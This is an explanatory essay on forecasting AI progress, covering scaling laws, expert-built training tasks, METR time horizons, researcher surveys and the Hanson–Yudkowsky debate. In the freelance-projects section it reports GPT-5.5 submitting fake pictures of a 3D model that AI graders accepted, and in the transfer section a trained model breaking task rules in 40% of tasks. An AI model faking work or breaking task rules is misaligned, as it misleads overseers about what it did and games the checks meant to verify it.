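Loss is the most predictable quantity, but predicting it still takes care. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (October 2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, no law was visible. With 64 it appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small errors still grew as they extrapolated to larger models, so they recommend using small experiments more to understand how a design behaves as it grows than to calculate an exact loss for a much larger model.

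Average performance over many tasks is also fairly predictable. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) relates a model's loss to its average error on a set of tasks, and leaves individual tasks to future work. The average can rise smoothly even if individual abilities appear suddenly. Suppose a benchmark contains 50 tasks, and models learn each one suddenly, but at different losses. The average then rises in steps of only two percentage points and looks smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar hypothesis, by Eric Michaud and co-authors, that language modelling consists of many separate skills that networks acquire one at a time. A smooth average therefore does not show which ability will appear next.

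Forecasts for single tasks are much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Developers make better forecasts once models have started to improve on a task. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted a larger model's performance on such a task from models with a thousandth of its compute. For tasks on which models still performed at chance, Snell and colleagues' own best forecast used models with about a quarter of the larger model's compute.

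Nobody can reliably predict which new abilities will appear and when. All of these methods start with an existing test, so they can't predict abilities that nobody thought to test. When an ability appears also depends on choices that no scaling law covers, including what text developers collect and what they do after pretraining. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred examples of a task were often enough to bring out an ability in a model that showed no sign of it when prompted.

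## How much current progress still depends on human experts

AI companies use this effect on a large scale by paying doctors, programmers, accountants and other specialists to write examples and practice tasks for their models. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared the practice to a "large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Expert systems in the 1980s encoded experts' reasoning as rules, whereas today's models learn from questions, worked answers and records of how experts did a job.

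Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. His example was Qwen3, a 2025 Alibaba model that performs far better than Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 despite having almost the same design. He credited most of the difference to training text that closely matched the skills that benchmarks measure. He put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such data, at around $1 billion each. He wrote mainly from experience and offered little detailed evidence.

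Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, quoted Millidge in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Patel noted that people can start a job without first practicing with every program they might need. If models were about to learn on the job in the same way, he reasoned, nobody would have to pay for tasks that teach them to use Excel or a web browser. He inferred that AI companies expect their models to keep learning poorly on the job.

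Patel's best example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told the biologist that training a network to do this would be easy. Patel thought that missed the point, because it isn't worth building a training set for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

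One objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for common tools, but thought most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company. His inference about the companies' beliefs is weaker, because a company that expects models to learn on the job within three years could still buy spreadsheet tasks now to sell a better product this year.

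### How an expert-built task works

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring in which a model practises and earns rewards for success. Suppose an accountant builds one about unpaid invoices. She sets up an imaginary company with an inbox, a chat service and a set of accounts. She writes a request for the model to send statements to clients who owe money, following company policy. The policy, which is in an old email, is that nobody gets a statement for less than $50. Finally, she writes a rubric, a checklist for marking whether the right clients received statements for the right amounts and whether all other records stayed unchanged.

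Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, describe five sets of tasks built by experts for Surge AI, where both of them work. In the programming tasks, an expert asks for a change to a real piece of software, and the model earns a reward only if the result passes every one of a set of hidden tests. Where no simple program can check the answer, another language model marks it against the rubric. Two of the sets use this formula:

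reward = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5

Here c is the share of the rubric's criteria that the answer meets, and a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, and one that meets all ten scores 1. Meeting the last criterion adds 0.4, while each of the others adds about 0.07.

The model attempts each task several times. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The training algorithm subtracts the average, 0.6, from each reward, which leaves +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the first attempt more likely and those in the last less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the algorithm discards those attempts, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails.

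In an expert system, the accountant would have to write a rule to check the policy before sending a statement. In the training environment, she only defines success, and the model has to learn that reading the inbox helps. It may then look for instructions in other kinds of work too, but she can't correct a mistaken habit by hand.

Writing rubrics also involves some of the old difficulty of putting experts' knowledge into words. Surge AI's benchmark GDP.pdf tests models with questions about professional documents. AI agents that audited its rubrics judged 49 criteria to be broken and 27 more to need a clearer instruction. One of Mehta and Chen's models scored 24.2% with the original rubrics and 31.0% with the corrected ones. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found rubrics inadequate for tasks such as design, because work could meet every item and still fall below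 professional standards. Forsythe had made a similar point about expertise that people can't easily state.

### Sutton's criticism of language models

Sutton thinks language models rely too heavily on human knowledge even before anyone adds expert tasks. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that they use massive computation, as his 2019 essay recommended, but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". More human text makes them better, which feels good to the people adding it. He expects them to reach the limits of that text and be outperformed by systems that learn from experience, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

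Sutton also objects that language models have no real goal. A reinforcement learner takes an action, observes the result and gets a reward, so it can test what it has learned. In pretraining, a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but nothing in the process defines the right thing to say. Sutton does not accept next-token prediction as a goal, because predicting a token doesn't change the world.

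Patel replied that imitation gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience, because the model can then get some answers right and earn rewards for them. He compared this to hunting seals in the Arctic, which involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so young hunters copy their elders first and make small improvements later. Sutton called imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but said that in practice researchers always get locked into that approach. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) later compared human text to fossil fuels, which a civilisation may need to burn before it can move on to renewable energy.

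Arithmetic supports Patel about the starting point. An untrained network that picks at random from 50,000 tokens has about one chance in 10^47 of producing a particular ten-token answer. In practice, every attempt would earn zero reward, so the algorithm would have nothing to reinforce. Go programs avoid this problem because one side wins every game, even when both play at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games. Sutton's forecast could still be right, because a system could start from human text and still owe most of its later ability to experience.

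### Dividing progress between data, algorithms and compute

Patel and a co-author published an experiment in September 2026 that tested Millidge's claim about data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model (choices such as the network's design and the learning rate) and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

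With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, training on the newest text was 12.0 times as efficient as training on the 2019 text, meaning that a model needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. The newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7 times. Together, the newest text and recipe improved efficiency by about 1.57 times a year, or roughly 15 times over the six years, which is less than the gain of about 44 times that multiplying the separate figures would give. The separate figures are therefore better for comparing the effects of text and recipe than for calculating the total gain.

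The budget was about 59,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, which could bias the comparison in favor of data. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot, whereas a large model can absorb plenty of mediocre text. Many recipe improvements also help only at scale, for example by keeping a long training run from breaking down.

The experiment also leaves out the kind of data Millidge was writing about. Most of the collections came from the same broad crawl of the web, and people improved them by gathering more pages and filtering them better, partly with programs that predict which pages will help a model. Nobody hired doctors to write new material. One collection, the Pile, included medical papers and court opinions, and it did worse than ordinary web pages on these benchmarks. Specialist text seems to have helped little on a test of general questions. The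 experiment is decent evidence that data matters, at least for small models, but it provides almost no evidence about how much experts contribute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed algorithmic improvements from a small model, one at a time and together, and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. They then asked whether some improvements help more as compute grows.

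The most important change was the switch from LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a running memory, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. A Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets gives a gain of 352 times. Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

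These numbers depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest model the team trained had only 29 million parameters. They also depend on the baseline. If developers kept enlarging one modern type of Transformer without changing its design, its efficiency advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, but its advantage over a standard Transformer would stay at a factor of two. A forecaster who used LSTMs as the baseline could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress when developers had only built larger models.

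Gundlach and colleagues' results support the emergent-capability view on one point, since neither of the two big improvements they identify contains any knowledge of medicine or law. But they did not vary the training data, and differences in data might explain some of the remaining 6.5-fold gap between their total and the earlier estimate. Their study also stops in 2023 and, like Patel's, covers only pretraining. Companies use expert-built tasks mostly in post-training, so neither study measures how much those tasks contribute.

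### Results that experts did not supply

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which showed that a language model can get much better at reasoning without expert demonstrations. Researchers gave a pretrained model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, without worked solutions, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a set response format. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew longer, and it went back to check its own steps more often.

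People still wrote the problems, and the pretraining text was full of human reasoning. Zichen Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek's base model sometimes corrected itself even before reinforcement learning, so this training may have strengthened a habit that came from human writing. DeepSeek also added thousands of worked examples when it trained R1, the model it released for general use, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. Even so, experts had to supply far less than a full solution to each problem.

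In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found something that no expert knew. According to The Decoder, it disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Erdős thought that, for a large number of points in a plane, no arrangement could have many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a well-chosen grid. The number of pairs in a grid depends on its spacing. If 10,000 points form a 100 by 100 square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart, there are 19,800 such pairs. If the grid shrinks so that five steps make one unit, there are 56,248, because points three steps across and four steps up from each other now count too.

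No expert could have supplied the proof, although the model had learned its mathematics from what people had written. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports both new results and work on a known one. The model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which required new results. In 30 hours, it also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s, into a form that a computer can check.

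*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists further results from the same year, including AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected machines to begin original research only after people had hand-coded common sense, but language models reached that stage without the hand-coding.

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case because a proof checker can score an attempt without human help. In his interview with Patel, Sutton similarly distinguished mathematical problems, which he said are more like planning, from the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of actions by observing them.

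### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers work that is much harder to score. Mazeika and colleagues gathered 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

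In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. According to Xinzhiyuan, a Chinese technology outlet, the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update put Claude Fable 5 at 16.1%. In November, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, more than 16 times the best rate 13 months earlier. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that companies can't simply train on the answers.

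Better models were only part of the cause. For the July test, the researchers gave each agent a second AI that inspected its work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. People designed the inspection loop, but they put no knowledge of architecture or animation into it.

The rise is strong evidence against Patel's view that models lack the abilities to do much valuable work, at least for self-contained projects. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and a freelance brief contains most of the background that an employee would have to learn on the job. The rise is weaker evidence about how much progress depends on experts. A company could have bought thousands of practice tasks in the same 23 fields, and the gains would then come partly from experts'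 work. The overall rate would look the same if the model had picked up those skills from general training.

Experts were still needed to judge the results. When the July researchers tried AI graders, the graders overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model itself would have noticed. A company that used such a grader to train an AI would have rewarded it for the fakes.

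Another test comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Hong tested six models, including newer versions of those two, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). These tasks require a model to gather context from inside an organisation, the skill Patel thought companies could not build in beforehand. But they come from one small employer, so they can't show how models would do in most jobs.

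### Failures on easy questions

Models that can prove new theorems still make mistakes that a child would avoid. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

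Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so the test overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The best models solved at least one question in every family when given several tries. They failed mostly because they were unreliable, which is a different problem from MYCIN's brittleness.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a similar weakness. Eight models tried each of its 2,876 visual questions three times, and for 16% of the questions, no model answered correctly in any attempt. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first outright in 11 of the 21 visual abilities tested but scored lower than a weaker model in others, such as colour perception.

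One explanation for the uneven results is that companies have bought a great deal of expert help with programming and finance but much less practice at counting mugs. That would fit the expert-systems view, in which models are good mainly at what people have taught them. Another explanation is that people rarely write down what anyone can see, so even a great deal of text describes such things poorly. Both explanations predict the same failures. Researchers could help distinguish them by training models on more pictures of everyday scenes and then testing a different visual skill.

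### Contribution and transfer

How much experts contribute to a model is a separate question from how much that contribution helps in other fields. A medical student learns almost everything from experts, yet can later treat patients whose cases no teacher discussed. Similarly, a model could gain a lot from expert-built tasks and apply what it learned in fields where no expert had helped. The expert-systems view is right about where knowledge comes from if experts contribute a lot, but it is right that progress comes one domain at a time only if little of what the model learns from them transfers to other domains.

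Mehta and Chen provide some of the best evidence on both. They started from Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open model from Nvidia, and trained a separate version on each of their five sets of tasks. On 12 benchmarks related to the training, scores rose by 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points. The table shows how some of the gains changed on tests less similar to the training tasks.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gain (points) |
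|---|---|---|
| Software changes | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with agent software used in training | +6.3 |
| Software changes | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with other agent software | +1.6 |
| Software changes | SWE-bench Verified | −0.5 |
| Reading charts | Chartography, with image and coding tools | +11.2 |
| Reading charts | Chartography, without tools | +0.2 |
| Answering questions about PDFs | GDP.pdf | +13.8 |
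| Answering questions about PDFs | AutomationBench (office tasks) | +8.0 |

The chart results suggest that training taught the model to measure charts with code but did little to improve its vision. The model in the last row had never been trained on office tasks, but it had learned to look things up. On one task, the original model couldn't find a spreadsheet of exchange rates and used rates from memory, while the trained version kept searching until it found the file. However, the trained version broke at least one of the task's rules in 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7% before training. Training on simulated office work made rule-breaking less common.

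So the gain transferred to one distant benchmark and hardly at all to several closer ones. Some of the small differences could be due to chance. Surge AI also sells the kind of tasks that the study tested. Each version was trained on only one set, so the results are weak evidence about a model trained in hundreds of fields.

A better experiment would leave out whole professions. Researchers could commission tasks in ten fields, from tax to radiology, and train one copy of a model on all ten. They would train ten more copies on nine fields each and test each copy on new, private tasks in the field it had missed. They could then calculate:

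transfer = (score without that field − starting score) / (score with all ten fields − starting score)

A result of 0 would mean that practice in other fields had not helped, and 1 would mean that the field's own experts had added nothing. On AutomationBench, training on simulated office work raised the score by 12.7 points and training on PDFs raised it by 8.0, which gives a rough ratio of 8.0/12.7 = 0.63.

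Every copy of the model would need the same amount of training, or the copies trained on nine fields would be at a disadvantage. Another copy should practise on program-generated tasks, to separate the value of expertise from the value of practice. Researchers could measure the experts' contribution by halving the paid expert hours and seeing how far the scores fell.

Researchers could then repeat the experiment with three, 30 and 100 fields. If transfer rose with the number of fields, each new profession would need less help from its experts, much as Lenat had hoped that later encyclopedia articles would need fewer new frames. If transfer stayed near zero, the hundredth profession would need about as much help as the first.

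## How each view forecasts future systems

How soon AI could do most intellectual work also depends on how much training in one field helps in others. If every field needs its own effort, a forecaster can ask specialists how far their fields have come and estimate how long the rest will take. If one learning process improves many fields at once, the forecaster has better reason to extend a trend in computing power or measured performance. Forecasts made in these two ways have differed by more than three centuries.

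### Asking specialists how far their field has come

Robin Hanson, the economist who argued with Yudkowsky about AI, proposed a simple calculation. Ask someone with long experience in a subfield of AI what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it has covered in that time. Call the fraction f and the number of years t. At the same pace, the whole distance takes t/f years, and t of them have already passed, so:

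remaining years = t/f − t = t(1 − f)/f

With t = 20, an answer of 10% implies another 180 years, and 5% implies another 380. Few people could reliably tell 5% from 10% when judging something this vague, yet the difference changes the forecast by 200 years.

Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson put the question to about 15 researchers he met. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers for the previous 20 years. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation and Claire Cardie 20% for language processing. Wendy Hall said 1% for computer-assisted training, which implies almost 2,000 more years at that rate. Two researchers thought computers had already passed people at constraint satisfaction, the task of finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling.

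AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI, had asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016, with t as the time each person had spent in the field. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies the calculation to both sets of answers.

| Group | Median years from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | 372 | 2392 |
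| All 2016 respondents | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016, broad fields such as "machine learning" | 32 | 2052 |
| 2016, narrow fields such as robotics | 44 | 2064 |
| 2016, under 10 years in the field | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016, at least 10 years in the field | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016, at least 20 years in the field | 142 | 2162 |

Forecasts varied much more with experience than with the breadth of the field. The median forecasts for broad and narrow fields differ by 12 years, while those of the newest and most experienced researchers differ by 118. Only eight people had 20 years' experience, so two or three different answers could have changed their median a great deal, but the 38 people with at least 10 years' experience show the same trend.

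Acceleration could explain the difference even if everyone is right about the past. Suppose that from 1996 to 2011 a field covered 5% of the distance, and by 2016 it had covered another 15%. Someone who worked in the field throughout saw it cover 20% in 20 years and would forecast another 80 years. Someone who joined in 2011 saw it cover three percentage points a year and would forecast about 27 more years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. AI Impacts also considers the possibility that newcomers overestimate recent progress.

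The calculation assumes that the average pace will continue and that human-level AI will arrive when the median subfield reaches that level. These assumptions fit the expert-systems view, although the researchers who answered in 2016 mostly worked on learned systems.

By late 2026 some of the individual forecasts already look poor. Mitchell's 2012 answer implies that analogical reasoning would reach human level in 2392. Eight years after that answer, GPT-3 scored above the average college applicant on a set of SAT analogies. A multiple-choice test covers only a small part of analogical reasoning, but the score still shows a lot of progress on a skill that was forecast to take 380 years. Mitchell may well have judged the previous 20 years correctly, but the calculation did not allow for an advance by people who were training a model to predict text rather than working on analogy. A specialist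 can report the pace of work inside a subfield, but that pace is of little use for predicting the effect of a general method from outside it.

### Extrapolating computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the other approach in his 1997 essay "When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?" He estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to match the human retina at detecting edges and motion. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second. He then extrapolated the long decline in the price of computing and concluded that cheap machines would be this powerful in the 2020s.

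Moravec was about right on the hardware. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers that went on sale in 2025, performs around 10^14 operations a second, though these are simpler than the operations he had in mind. But a machine that could run a mind still needs the program. Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take that card nearly 190 years.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast training compute instead in a 2020 draft report. She looked for biological processes that had produced human intelligence and estimated how much computation each involved. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (some 30 years) to mature, the total is 10^24 FLOP. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most weight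 to estimates in between, for training a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain. She combined these with forecasts for chip prices, algorithms and spending. Her median date for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

It is too early to judge that date, but her lowest estimate, 10^24 FLOP, has already failed. Chinchilla's training compute came within a factor of two of it in 2022, and the model had no effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 10^17, or about 56 doublings. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast compute will grow could still be wrong by decades, because nobody knows how much is needed.

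### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem because it measures what models can do. METR times skilled people on software tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the task length at which the best models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons at an 80% success rate were about one-fifth as long, and models did much worse on less structured tasks.

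In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its estimates using 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. To extend the trend, multiply by two for every doubling time that passes:

future horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

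For 365 days, the three doubling times give these forecasts.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 110 days. A 40-hour week is close to the middle forecast and twice what the original trend implied. The close match is partly luck, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the middle forecast could have been anywhere from 20 to 84 hours.

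Cotra, who now works at METR, had also expected slower progress. In January she forecast 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by March and that her forecast already seemed much too conservative.

A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as 40 hours, so reaching it would take another 5.6 doublings. If the trend continued, models would get there in the summer of 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in early 2030 at the original seven months. By either date, models would succeed half the time on tasks like METR's, which are mostly software tasks with answers that a program can check. METR (2026) also warns that a time horizon measures human labour, not how long an AI can work on its own. A model may take much more or less time than a person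 would.

Mistakes in the human times have a fairly small effect on these dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that these mistakes could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months. However, the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that has not been tested.

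Doublings can also differ in difficulty even when the trend is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are of nearly equal difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023, so part of the fast growth since then came from models crossing that range. This can't explain the growth in 2026, when the leading models were well above 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, the usual assumption that difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time held fairly well.

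### From benchmarks to ordinary work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon in real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart for the same models were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

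Some of the gap probably comes from requests that are impossible or too vague to act on. If 15% of employees' requests are like this, a model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Employees who know their company's software may also need much less time for a task than the outsiders METR uses for comparison, so the same task would count as shorter. Even so, a factor of 30 or 40 is large, and it matches the weak results on unstructured tasks that METR reported in 2025.

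METR's November update offers similar evidence. In one task, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use, and staff judged the results. Faisal reports that none was good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came close, however, while every model had clearly fallen short a year earlier. METR still has too few such tasks to fit a reliable trend.

The fast trend therefore deserves serious weight in forecasts about proofs and programs with automatic tests. For work that people have to judge, it has so far greatly overstated the level that models have reached, and there is little evidence on how quickly they are improving.

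### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating on their shared blog how an AI much more capable than people might arise. Yudkowsky thought one AI could improve its own design, use each improvement to find the next, and pass everyone else within weeks or even hours. He called this "foom". Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy, with no single project getting far ahead.

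Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed because they had different ideas about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought most of it was content, the huge stock of facts, methods and tools people have accumulated. He expected new systems to need that content too, and thousands of teams to supply it in small pieces. He admired Cyc for this reason and thought serious AI projects might import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the real world. He expected progress to depend on a few deep insights into how to build a mind, perhaps ten, perhaps only one or two. He thought a program built on them could quickly rebuild most of human knowledge and go beyond it.

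Hanson was therefore close to the expert-systems view on where knowledge comes from and how widely an advance spreads. Yudkowsky was close to the emergent-capability view on generality and surprise, but he didn't expect them to come from scale. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's if someone wrote the right program.

Compute thus mattered much more than Yudkowsky thought, which counts against his view. Hanson did better, because he had written that AI tends to succeed when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, which describes AlexNet well. But he also expected capable systems to combine many specialised parts, whereas companies used the extra computation to train single networks that learned their own content in many fields.

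Yudkowsky doubted that separate AI projects could easily share improvements, because in 2008 their designs had little in common. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out varied and then converge. Hanson was right about sharing, since most leading models now use the Transformer, and a better way of training one often works for the others. Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, which no leading system has needed.

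Both men later judged how parts of the debate had turned out. In his article for MIRI on AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky argued that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without improving their own code. He said he would have lost money betting against that speed, because reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

When Yudkowsky made a similar claim on Facebook about an AI Go program, Hanson answered on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that a small team can make a big advance in one product, and that a Go program is about as narrow as an ordinary software product. He argued that human-level AI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's, and that nations grow steadily because they combine many small innovations. He said he would change his mind if someone assembled a dataset of software projects and showed that AI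 advances were unusually large and general.

That was a good defence against the example of a program that only plays Go, but it works less well against language models, which gained abilities in law, programming and chemistry all from training on one objective. They learned those abilities mostly from human writing, though, which fits Hanson's claim that accumulated content would matter. Yudkowsky's prediction that a program could do without most of that content has so far come true only in closed worlds such as Go.

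The argument about self-improvement is unsettled, but there is now some evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR's central estimate is about twice the historical pace of progress, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74).

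A doubled pace is far short of foom, but it surprised professional AI forecasters. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues now all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 could do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Their forecast depends heavily on one estimate that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

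Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that members of their group published in 2025. Naam calculates that the same scenario overstates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real tasks that models can do. Both could be right, because the first comparison concerns the pace of research at Anthropic and the second concerns the length of tasks that models at OpenAI and Google can finish reliably. A research team can gain a lot from an assistant that does thousands of short tasks, as long as checking the results takes less time than doing the work. It may gain much less once people's judgment about what to try next becomes the main constraint.

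### Asking researchers for a date

Forecasts from surveys that ask for a date depend heavily on the question's wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the date was 2116.

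This 69-year gap is hard to justify, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption doesn't explain it. Perhaps people asked about "every task" imagine a general system, while people asked about "every occupation" go through jobs one by one and notice what is hard about each. The survey encouraged this job-by-job approach by first asking about particular jobs, including one the respondent expected to be among the last that machines could do. If so, the same researchers' reasoning was closer to one view or the other depending on the question. In the 2016 answers, people who described their field as machine learning in general implied an earlier date than people in its subfields, which is a smaller gap in the same direction.

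The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose spring 2026 results appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses a stricter definition of AGI. The system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that did happen by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. For superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, the median was 2047.

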